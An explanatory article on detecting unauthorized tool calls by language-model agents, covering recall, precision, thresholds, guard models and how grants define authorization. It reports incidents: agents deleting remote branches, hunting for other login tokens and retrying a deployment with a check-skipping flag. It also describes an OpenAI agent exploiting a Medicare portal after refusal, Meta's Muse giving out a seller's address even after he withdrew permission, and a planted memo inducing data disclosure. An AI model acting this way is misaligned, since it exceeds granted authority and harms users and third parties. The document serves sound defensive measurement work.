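# Unauthorized tool use by language-model agents: why it is hard to detect and how recall on it is measured

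## How does an agent use tools, and what does a detector of unauthorized use do?

A language-model agent is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that software runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the task is finished. The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a command line, a database or an email account. Unauthorized tool use is any attempted or completed use of a tool that no current permission covers. An attacker may cause it, for instance by planting instructions in an email that the agent will read, but it also happens without an attacker. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, keeps an internal log of such incidents with its own coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a few: the agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded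 an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live production database.

Developers build detectors to catch these actions and often publish a detector's recall, the share of unauthorized cases that it flags. The usefulness of a given recall figure depends on what information the detector receives, when it receives it, and how many false alarms it raises.

### One tool call from start to finish

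Take an office assistant with three tools: one queries the company database, one searches email and one sends email. An employee types "Summarize our unpaid invoices." The software around the model passes this request on, together with a description of each tool: its name, what it does, and a schema, meaning a specification of the arguments it accepts. The model answers with a tool call. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define a tool call as the structured output through which the model selects a tool and supplies values for its arguments. Here it might look like this:

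```
{ "id": "call_01",
  "name": "query_database",
  "input": { "table": "invoices", "status": "unpaid" } }
```

The three fields follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The identifier serves to match the result to the call later on.

At this point, nothing has queried the database yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the call, runs the query and sends the output back to the model in a new request, along with everything that came before. The model then either writes its answer or produces another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models. The exception is a few tools, including web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. This matters for detection because the customer's application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished.

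Suppose the query returns fourteen invoices. One row mentions a dispute, so the model calls the email-search tool, reads the correspondence, and writes the summary. Since that last output contains no tool call, the loop ends. The full record of the run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is the trajectory. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, write it as

$$\tau = (u, T, \{(a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_L, o_L)\})$$

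where $u$ is the user's request, $T$ the descriptions of the available tools, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the result that came back.

Suppose that, after reading the fourteen rows, the agent also proposes to email a payment reminder to every customer on the list. The employee asked only for a summary, so the emails are unauthorized, even though the tool exists, the addresses are right and the employee would presumably like the customers to pay. Dong and colleagues distinguish syntactic validity (the call fits the tool's interface) from semantic authorization (the task, purpose and destination permit the operation and the information it carries). Software can check syntactic validity against the schema, but semantic authorization depends on the grant, the permission specifying who allowed which action, and no field of the call contains it.

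### Where a detector can sit

Because the application runs the call, it can also refuse to run it. Dong and colleagues note that the surrounding software may validate, modify, block or execute whatever the model proposes. A detector can therefore check a call just before it runs. It can also check the incoming request earlier, or the finished trajectory later.

A text classifier, a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed, usually checks the incoming request. Guard models are language models trained for this job. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* calls this check an input guardrail and recommends it for stopping disallowed requests before the costly part of the work begins. In the invoice example, the guardrail correctly passes "Summarize our unpaid invoices". It also passes the request in the run that ends with fourteen reminders, because both runs start with the same request.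 When several agents hand work to one another, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, so OpenAI's guide recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

That is the position just before execution. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the detector's job there as computing a label

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

from the proposed action $a_t$, the history $H_t$ of earlier actions and results, the user's request $u$ and the tool descriptions $T$. In the invoice run such a detector receives the email call while the email is still unsent, and a flag can block the call or pause the run until a person approves it. This arrangement is in wide use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier judges each proposed call that simpler rules have not already let through, and in August 2026 the company switched several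 subscription plans to it, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced. The price of the position is that the detector has to decide quickly, call after call, without knowing what the agent will do next.

A detector that reads the finished trajectory can notice that an agent looked up customer records, then bank details, then an outside address, where each step alone would pass as routine. The task is still not easy. *ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories averaging nine turns, and the strongest judge in its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 76.7% (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, defined below, and recall). The verdict also arrives after the fourteen emails have gone out. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study detectors in this position in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, and they are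 explicit that recall there counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not prevented actions.

*PASTABench* (2026) criticizes both of the later positions. It argues that checks on single steps treat each action in isolation and miss risk that builds up, and that checks on whole trajectories come too late to intervene. The second criticism is true by definition, because a whole trajectory can be checked only after it ends. The first is too broad, because it applies only to detectors that are given the tool call without its history. Under Mou and colleagues' definition, the detector receives the entire history up to the current step.

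One model can also serve in more than one position. Zheng and colleagues trained a guard that accepts either a finished trajectory or a partial one ending in a candidate action. Abbasi and colleagues took a monitor built to judge single actions, ran it over every step of completed runs, and counted a run as flagged if the monitor flagged any step. Recall over calls is quite different from recall over whole runs, and a reader can't tell from a detector's name which one is being reported.

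### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the office assistant proposes 10,000 tool calls over several months, and 10 of them are unauthorized. A detector checks every call before it runs and flags 48. These numbers are invented but not wildly unrealistic.

| | Unauthorized | Authorized | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,950 | 9,952 |
| All calls | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

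Everything that follows is a ratio of two cells in this table:

- Prevalence is the share of all calls that are truly unauthorized: 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of unauthorized calls that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of unauthorized calls that it misses: 2 of 10, or 20%. It is always one minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of authorized calls that it flags: 40 of 9,990, or 0.4%.
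- Precision is the share of flagged calls that are truly unauthorized: 8 of 48, or 17%.

People often confuse recall and precision, both of which are calculated from the same 8 catches. Recall divides them by the 10 unauthorized calls, which gives 80%. Precision divides them by the 48 alarms, which gives about 17%, so five in six alarms are false.

Accuracy, the share of all calls that get the right label, is close to useless here. The detector in the table scores 99.6%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 99.9%. On real test sets, too, accuracy can favor a detector that misses almost every unsafe step. Mou and colleagues ran several models on 1,220 agent steps, 352 of them unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a guard model for chat content, caught 1.7% of the unsafe steps with 71% accuracy. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, caught all of them with 56% accuracy.

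Precision has a different weakness: it moves with prevalence even when the detector stays exactly the same. Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

At the recall and false-positive rate in the table, precision is 17% at a prevalence of 0.1%, 67% at 1% and above 99% at 50%. Test sets tend to have a prevalence near the top of that range. In *ATBench*, 497 of the 1,000 trajectories are unsafe. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. Precision on such a test set is therefore not a good guide to precision in an office where nearly every call is authorized.

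Recall and the false-positive rate do not contain $\pi$, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they still depend on which cases are in the test. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors is a simple statistical model that reads tool names and features such as run length. It flagged 12% of plainly benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At an assumed attack rate of 2%, that difference alone lowers its precision from 12% to 4%.

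A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per call or per run. If false alarms are independent, a detector with a 0.4% false-positive rate per call has about an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a run of 50 harmless calls.

These calculations require knowing the true label of all 10,000 calls. In live use, the 2 unauthorized calls that the detector missed look like any other call that went through, so recall has to be estimated.

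### The decision threshold

Many detectors give each case a score $f$ and flag it when $f \geq \theta$, where $\theta$ is the decision threshold. Lowering $\theta$ can only add flags. The new flags usually include both correct detections and false alarms, so recall and the false-positive rate tend to rise together, and neither can fall. If $\theta$ is set to the lowest possible score, the detector flags every case, which gives 100% recall but, for the office assistant, only 0.1% precision.

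A language model acting as judge also has a threshold, though it may be less visible. Abbasi and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to the word "true" when stating its conclusion as a score. If the judge returns only yes or no, the wording of its instructions sets the threshold. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code runs in two stages, whose inputs differ only in the last instruction. The fast stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", and the slow stage reasons carefully about only the actions that the fast stage flagged. On its own, the fast stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real overeager actions (unauthorized steps that an agent took in pursuit of a legitimate task). With both stages running, Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

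At those rates, the fast stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 unauthorized calls in the table above, which assumes an invented total of 10,000 calls, and would raise some 850 false alarms. The full pipeline would catch about 8 and raise 40. The fast stage would therefore catch one more unauthorized call but cause roughly 800 more interruptions, which helps explain why Anthropic shipped the full pipeline despite its lower recall.

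A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. In Mou and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had perfect recall but also flagged about 62% of the safe steps (calculated from the paper's accuracy and class counts). Zheng and colleagues report accuracy on both unsafe and safe cases for several guards. AgentDoG judged 98.8% of unsafe cases correctly but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it flagged nearly three in four harmless cases. TS-Guard got 74.7% of unsafe cases and 94.4% of safe ones right. Ranking by recall puts AgentDoG well ahead, but few offices would keep using a guard that raises so many false alarms.

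Nor does similar recall imply similar detectors. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds for four detectors so that each would flag 80% of the attacked runs in the training data. On the test runs their recall came out between 76% and 80%, while their false-positive rates ranged from zero to 28%. At a 2% attack rate that is the difference between 15 alerts per 1,000 sessions and 294. (The detector with no false alarms had mostly picked up traces of how the synthetic data came about, and on a second benchmark it did no better than chance.)

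A threshold also works less well on data other than the data used to choose it. A fifth detector in the same study, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool names, was set for 80% recall but reached 68% on test runs of the same kind. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the simple statistical model on a field of work whose tools were absent from its training data, such as banking or medicine, its false-positive rate at the training threshold rose to between 50% and 72%, depending on the field.

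## When does a tool call count as unauthorized?

Measuring recall, precision and the false-positive rate requires someone to first label each call as authorized or unauthorized. The fourteen payment reminders were easy to label. Many real calls are harder, and people who agree on all the facts of a case can still label it differently.

### What a grant has to cover

The office assistant could send the fourteen reminders, but nobody had authorized it to. Dong and colleagues describe a similar difference between being able to access information and being authorized to share it. In one of their examples, an agent may see a user's occupation to route a support request but may not send the occupation to a marketing service. Ordinary tool permissions cannot express this difference because they specify only whether the agent may use a tool, not which information it may put into the call or where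 that information may go.

A grant is a permission in force: someone has allowed an actor to take an action on a resource, for a purpose and for a period. A tool call is unauthorized if no grant in force covers its actor, action, resource, purpose and time. If $G_t$ is the set of grants in force at time $t$, then for a call $c$ made at that time

$$c \text{ is unauthorized} \iff \text{no } g \in G_t \text{ covers the actor, action, resource and purpose of } c$$

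Failed attempts count too. A server that rejects the call has limited the damage, but it has not supplied a grant.

The formula requires a single grant that covers the whole call. Suppose the employee lets the assistant read customers' addresses for the summary and also lets it send email to colleagues. Those two permissions do not combine into permission to email the customers. A September 2026 dispute over a Toronto man's home address depended on this requirement.

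### Where grants are written, and which one prevails

Whether a tool call is authorized depends on at least four sources. Access controls, such as account roles, file permissions and the scope of a login token, are the part that ordinary software can enforce without interpreting anyone's wishes. The operator, the organization that deploys the agent, adds policies, such as requiring a review before anyone changes the live system. The user authorizes what they ask for. Third parties also have rights over things the agent can reach, such as a colleague's job on a shared computing cluster or a government agency's server. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

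When these sources conflict, it is sensible to apply the narrowest one, because nobody can grant a permission they do not hold. A user's request for a file does not authorize the agent to bypass the file owner's lock, and an agent with broad access is still limited to what the user requested. Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that an agent's authority should match its current task, whatever access it received at deployment. Anthropic partly applies this principle in its coding agent, Claude Code. Many users had stored blanket permission to run any shell command, for convenience, and Claude Code drops such rules when it enters automatic mode.

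A user can lift a restriction that protects only them, such as a default against deleting their own files, by explicitly asking for the action, but they cannot lift one that protects a colleague or a stranger.

Missing rules cause more trouble than conflicting ones. For example, the office assistant's written rules may neither permit it to open the invoices table nor forbid it to email customers. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organizations check against a vague, unwritten one.

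### The kinds of unauthorized call

A tool call is most clearly unauthorized when nobody gave the agent permission to use the tool. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, reported that Meta's personal agent, Muse, monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from his messages, although he had not given it access. Meta's spokesman replied that users must opt in to the integration by turning on two separate settings. Both sides accept that the agent needs permission for such access, but they disagree about whether Aten gave it.

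In a subtler case, the agent can be allowed to use a tool but use it on something outside its permissions. If the employee asks the assistant to email the invoice summary to the finance director, and it also copies in an outside accountant, only the second recipient is unauthorized. The tool, the action and the content are all allowed. The same problem arises when the agent acts on a file in the wrong folder or makes a payment from the wrong account.

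Some tool calls are authorized only once the user confirms them. According to Mint, Meta says that Muse needs the user's permission for sensitive actions such as sending email or making a purchase. An agent that makes a purchase before the user answers the permission request has acted without authorization, even if the user was about to say yes.

Private data disclosed in a tool call's arguments is easy to overlook, because the user may have wanted the call itself. Dong and colleagues gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models the ordinary task of preparing a product offer, along with an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A planted memo claimed that the offer required these details. The study crossed six levels of pressure in the memo with four levels of privacy policy, for 24 sessions per configuration and 120 in all. Depending on the configuration,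 models put protected details into the call in 20.8% to 75% of sessions. They broke the policy 40 times in the 90 sessions that the paper counts as restricted. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. The samples are small and the calls reached only a local recorder, so the results show what models propose, not how much data leaks from real offices.

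A tool call can also be unauthorized when an agent has been refused something and tries to get it another way. Arora thinks a monitoring system should treat any such attempt after a denial as a warning sign. That is good advice for a monitor but too broad as a definition, because an agent that finds a database locked and then looks up the same figure in a published report has done nothing wrong. The second attempt is unauthorized if the refusal covered the information itself and not just the first route. Anthropic draws a similar line when it instructs its agent, after a block, to look for a safer path without trying to get around the boundary.

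Finally, permitted steps can add up to a result that nobody permitted. Suppose an agent may query total salaries by department but may not see anyone's individual pay. It asks for one department's total in March and again in April, and the only change in between is that one person joined. The difference between the totals is that person's salary. Each query is allowed on its own, so the second is unauthorized only if the grant also limits what the agent may find out. Arora offers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case where roughly 700 OpenAI agents each looked harmless and only the group was dangerous. It is an imperfect example because the attack also involved exploiting security vulnerabilities, which nobody had authorized any single agent to do.

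### Anthropic's five examples

Anthropic published five cases, adapted from its internal incident log, that it wants its permission classifier to block. In each case, the user had given the agent a legitimate task.

| What the agent did | What it had permission for | What the permission lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches", it issued a delete for remote branches that matched a pattern | Tidying branches, perhaps only local ones | The resource: the user had not mentioned remote branches |
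| After a login error, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | The task, with the credentials meant for it | The purpose: the tokens might belong to a different task |
| Asked to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Cancelling one job, the user's own | The resource: the user had not identified that job, and someone else might own it |
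| To get help with debugging, it tried to put a script on GitHub Gist, an outside code-sharing service | Debugging the script | The action and the recipient: nobody had agreed to publish the code |
| When a check stopped a software deployment, it retried with an option that skips the check | Deploying software that passes the check | The action: nobody had allowed it to skip a safeguard on what might be shared infrastructure |

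Anthropic words most of its reasons as possibilities. The user *may* have meant local branches, and the job *could* have belonged to someone else. So Anthropic blocks these calls because it lacks evidence that a grant covers them, not because it knows that none does. The closest match by name may well have been the right job, in which case the request did cover it. Blocking is still sensible, because a deletion is hard to undo and asking the user takes little time. But a test set that counts every call not shown to be authorized as a positive case will contain more positives than one that counts only calls that were in fact unauthorized.

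### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia gained access to non-public files on a government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament and dates them to between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

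Anyone may use the portal's public interface to look up statistics, so the agent had permission to do that. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had granted access to the files behind it, and OpenAI could not do so on the agency's behalf. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system's blocks amounted to "no" and the agent found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and the access unauthorized. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but access without permission is unauthorized even if it causes no harm.

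Marles also said that the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, including the Institute's, appeared normal and involved only public information. The later timeline complicates that account. If the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute, there was no breach, but the attempt was very likely unauthorized. It would then belong in a count of unauthorized calls but not in a count of breaches.

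The delay matters for measuring recall. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The team found it in a retrospective review of billions of runs, begun after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the government announced the breach on 24 September. Australian government systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

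The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. But OpenAI did not know about this run until the August review, so a recall figure calculated in July from the incidents then known would have left it out.

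### Muse and "Allow Always"

There is little doubt about how to label the Medicare case. In the Muse case, the user had pressed a button that granted some permission, and the dispute is over what that permission covered.

Muse was released on 22 September 2026. Two days later, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. On 26 September, Muse agreed on a price for a keyboard, sent the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. According to the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27 and left at 9:38.

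Robb first said that he had never approved any of this. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that he gave a fuller account after talking to Meta. Muse had offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always", and he had chosen "Allow Always", expecting that it would still request approval before accepting an offer. Meta's David Singleton said that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and properly requested permission. Meta's review found no breach of its privacy controls, and the company promised to make the prompt clearer. Muse, however, wrote to Robb that he had given a pickup location for setting up the sale and had separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly treated the two together as permission to send out the address.

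If that explanation is accurate, Muse combined two grants and the disclosure was unauthorized. But a language model's account of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence, especially when the model is apologizing to an annoyed user. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report, states, however, that the reply template already contained the address, which Robb had entered himself. If Robb's approval extended to that template, one grant covered the message, and his complaint is about a badly worded prompt.

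The disagreement between Robb and Meta does seem to come from the wording. Choosing between "once" and "always" sets how long a permission lasts, but they disagree about which actions it covers. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta had designed Muse for permissions limited to a task, a service, a transaction or a period, so finer distinctions were available in principle.

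Two later details are harder to dispute. Robb says he told Muse to stop giving out his address, asked friends to test it, and saw it give the address to five people. If so, he had withdrawn any permission he had given, and those five messages were unauthorized under any interpretation. For another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that this was an error by the agent.

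### Harmful content, prompt injection and plain error

Guard models for chat check text for harmful content, but whether a tool call is authorized depends on what someone has permitted. Muse's first message to the keyboard buyer, "Yep still available!", is harmless, but whether Muse was allowed to send it depends on a setting. A security tester's agent, by contrast, may send alarming code to a client's server with the client's full consent. A call can also be both harmful and unauthorized, as when an agent sends threats from a user's account unasked.

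Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to read, is one cause of unauthorized calls. In Dong and colleagues' memo example, the task and the tool stay the same and only the disclosed details change. An injection can also fail and produce no unauthorized call, and none of Anthropic's five examples needs an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect, an injection has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own (which the company said it did not currently see in practice). The remedy in all four cases is to block the action, so a detector can be right without knowing the cause.

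A mistaken tool call can be authorized or unauthorized. If an agent deletes a shared database because it believes the database is a test copy, the call is unauthorized even though the mistake is honest. An assistant that accidentally summarizes last year's invoices has also made a mistake, but it has stayed within its permissions. The message "Yep I'm here!" was false, but it was authorized if Robb's setting covered automatic replies. In that case, a detector of unauthorized calls that didn't flag the message should not be charged with a miss.

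Unauthorized tool use also differs slightly from acting against the user's wishes. According to Mint, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had 44 incidents in its database by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. That criterion would exclude a case in which an agent violates a stranger's rights while doing exactly what its user wants.

### Strict and purposive readings

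On a strict reading, whatever nobody has granted is forbidden. On a purposive reading, a request also grants whatever the task plainly needs.

Anthropic takes a fairly strict approach, instructing its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to take "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. The advantage is that the agent's opinion about what would be helpful never counts as permission. Infosecurity Magazine similarly recommends that a policy layer make and record each decision independently of the model's reasoning.

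Nobody can apply the strict reading literally, though. "Summarize our unpaid invoices" does not mention a database, so a literal reader would block the agent's first query. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions. The agent may install software packages that the project already lists, use standard login procedures and push its work to its current branch. The classifier does not check ordinary edits inside the project folder. Each exception is a purposive judgment that Anthropic made in advance for all its users.

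When no exception applies, a strict rule interrupts users more often. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that saw only the tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Sending every doubtful case to a person is also flawed, because people stop reading the prompts. Claude Code users accept 93% of them, though that figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably deserve approval. Meta's executives raised the same worry about reflexive approval when they introduced Muse.

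The purposive reading is closer to how people delegate to each other. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* notes that Meta had named Marketplace-style negotiation as something Muse is for, and a buyer needs an address to collect a keyboard. But "needs" can be read broadly. The agent with the login error needed a token, and the agent at the Medicare portal needed its figures. Someone has to judge when a need is plain, and if the agent does, an overeager agent will authorize its own calls.

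A defender of the purposive reading can reply that the proper test is whether the person entitled to decide would have agreed if asked. This test easily settles the Medicare portal case, since Services Australia would have refused. It is less helpful in Robb's case. He wanted to sell the keyboard and had entered the address himself, so a reasonable guess about his wishes could have gone either way. He would have liked to be asked, but reasoning about the sale would not have revealed that.

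In practice, both companies mix the strict and purposive readings. Muse is supposed to request approval for more sensitive actions and to proceed with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized, which resembles Anthropic's exceptions. It seems most defensible to apply the purposive reading to actions that are reversible and touch only the user's own things, and the strict reading to anything that is hard to undo, reaches outside the organization or affects other people. That would allow the invoice query but require the agent to ask before sending a home address to a stranger. It would also stop four of Anthropic's five examples. The fifth, the search for tokens, is harder to classify because reading configuration files changes nothing until the agent uses what it finds, but Anthropic blocks it too.

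The choice of reading changes the measurements. In the 30 sessions that Dong and colleagues do not count as restricted, models disclosed personal details 20 times. A strict reader would call all 20 disclosures unauthorized, while a purposive reader would first ask whether the offer required those details. Of the office assistant's 10,000 calls, 10 were unauthorized, and the detector caught 8 of them and raised 40 false alarms. If a strict reader relabels 20 of the other calls as unauthorized, including 4 of the false alarms, recall falls from 80% to 40% (12 of 30) and precision rises from 17% to 25% (12 of 48), although the detector has flagged the same calls.

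## Why does the text of a request or command often fail to show that it is unauthorized?

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, the text that a detector reads may not contain the facts that the labels depend on. "Export the payroll table" is authorized when it comes from a payroll manager, but not when it comes from a contractor who is there to fix the printers. The text specifies only two of the five things that a grant has to cover, the action and the resource. If the manager moves to another department on Friday and types the same words on Monday, the request is no longer authorized.

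The tool call that follows doesn't show whether the action is authorized either, since it contains a table name and a file format and is identical for both people. A shell command (an instruction typed at a computer's command line) may not even show what the agent is about to do, because it may run a script whose contents aren't in the command.

### Content categories and permissions

Text is easier to classify when the subject is something like weapons or child abuse, because the topic itself is evidence. A provider that refuses to help anyone make nerve gas doesn't need to know who is asking. Even then, the text can be ambiguous, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose. But a provider can often refuse both without doing much harm, whereas a company that blocks every payroll export can't pay its staff.

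Meta's Llama Guard models extend content categories to tool use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained version 3 on 13 hazard categories from an existing taxonomy, such as violent crimes, hate and elections, and added a fourteenth, Code Interpreter Abuse, for tool calls. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card of the next version, this category covers attempts to abuse a code interpreter, including denial-of-service attacks, escapes from an isolated environment and exploits that gain extra privileges. *Description of S14*, an exchange on a Llama Guard discussion page, gives an unsafe example in which a user asks for a script that sends phishing emails. The abuse is explicit in that request, but an agent that exports the payroll table with an ordinary database query has not abused a code interpreter, regardless of who asked for the export.

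The standard prompt in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes the categories, the user's messages and the model's answers, but has no field for the user's identity or permissions. Developers can write their own categories, so a company could add one for payroll exports, but the guard would then flag the manager's request along with the contractor's. The existing privacy category has the same problem because it covers sensitive nonpublic personal information, which payroll tables contain.

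Other taxonomies are similar. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 taxonomies and could classify 144 category definitions. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. The audit was about child safety and did not look for permission categories, but neither output nor intent determines whether an action is permitted. The contractor may honestly believe that the export is part of the job and still lack permission for it.

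Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, tested guard models on pairs of trajectories with identical messages and an identical final action. Only the schema of the called tool differed, and that difference made one trajectory in each pair unsafe. They measured how often a guard gave the unsafe trajectory the higher score, where guessing would give 50%. Three guard models scored at or below chance. On separate pairs in which one trajectory contained harmful content, all three scored above 70%.

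In this experiment, though, the distinguishing fact was in the guards' input. Jiao and Anderson could detect it in the guards' internal activations, where a simple linear measure ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, but the guards' verdicts did not reflect it. A classifier trained on such activations had a mean F1 score of 86.2% on benchmarks represented in its training, compared with 62.3% for the strongest existing guard. Its lead was much smaller on benchmarks absent from its training (65.7% against 61.1%).

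Training a guard on tool calls does not stop it from judging them by topic. When Zheng and colleagues sorted their own guard's errors, the largest group of false alarms, 134 cases or 43.6%, were harmless uses of sensitive tools. They conclude that the guard can give too much weight to which tool is called and too little to whether the call is authorized. For example, a guard might flag a payroll export because the tool's name sounds risky, even though the payroll manager runs it every month as part of the job.

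### The ceiling on recall

The payroll manager's request is what this field might call the safe twin of the contractor's: an authorized or harmless case whose visible text is identical to that of a dangerous one. Let $x$ be everything that a classifier receives about a case, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that it flags a case with that input. For a classifier with a fixed threshold, $q(x)$ is 0 or 1; for a language model that samples its answers, it can lie in between. Both members of a pair have the same $x$ and therefore the same $q(x)$. Over $n$ pairs, the expected recall $R_{\text{twin}}$ and false-positive rate $F_{\text{twin}}$ are the same average:

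$$R_{\text{twin}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i) = F_{\text{twin}}$$

When proper and improper exports give a classifier the same input, it blocks both at the same rate. If it blocks 90% of the improper exports, it will also block 90% of the proper ones. A larger model or better training can't separate the two rates, and lowering the threshold raises both.

Now suppose that a share $s$ of all unauthorized cases have safe twins, and let $R_{\text{other}}$ be the recall on the rest. Since $R_{\text{other}}$ cannot exceed 1,

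$$R = s\,F_{\text{twin}} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{other}} \;\leq\; 1 - s\,(1 - F_{\text{twin}})$$

If $s$ is 30% and the false-positive rate on the twins is 1%, recall can be at most $1 - 0.3 \times 0.99$, or 70.3%, even for a classifier that catches every case without a twin.

The 1% is the false-positive rate on the twins, which may differ from the rate over all authorized cases. Suppose twins make up a share $t$ of authorized cases, with the same mix of texts as their unauthorized counterparts. An overall false-positive rate of $F$ then allows $F_{\text{twin}}$ to be as high as $F/t$. With $F$ at 1% and $t$ at 10%, the classifier can flag a tenth of the twins, and the ceiling rises to 73%. With $t$ at 1%, it can flag all of them, and there is no ceiling. This helps less in practice, because flagging twins can produce many false alarms for each catch. If the payroll manager exports the table 200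 times for every improper export, the classifier raises 200 false alarms for each improper export it catches, all of them about the person whose job is to export the table.

Unauthorized requests and commands can be hard to identify from their text even when they don't exactly match authorized ones. For any classifier, recall minus the false-positive rate, $R - F$, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the inputs of unauthorized and authorized cases. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that an unauthorized input falls in the set and the probability that an authorized one does. It is 1 when the two groups never overlap and 0 when they look the same, in which case recall cannot exceed the false-positive rate. When the wording is similar, recall can exceed the false-positive rate only slightly.

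### A build command with two outcomes

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this argument experimentally with coding agents. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes a common command, `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on the Makefile, a file of build instructions in the project. In one workspace it deletes only the build folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. An approval system that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

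YoloFS-Ext, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, extends the earlier YoloFS suite and contains 102 dangerous tasks drawn from 13 small projects. In each task, the user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as deploy the project, by running a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. The harmful code is in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts or in a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and project files, but with a tool that does only the job. Blocking a twin is therefore always a false alarm. The labels are easy to assign with full information. When Wu and colleagues showed two language models the complete code and the resulting file changes, both models judged all 204 tasks correctly in all three runs.

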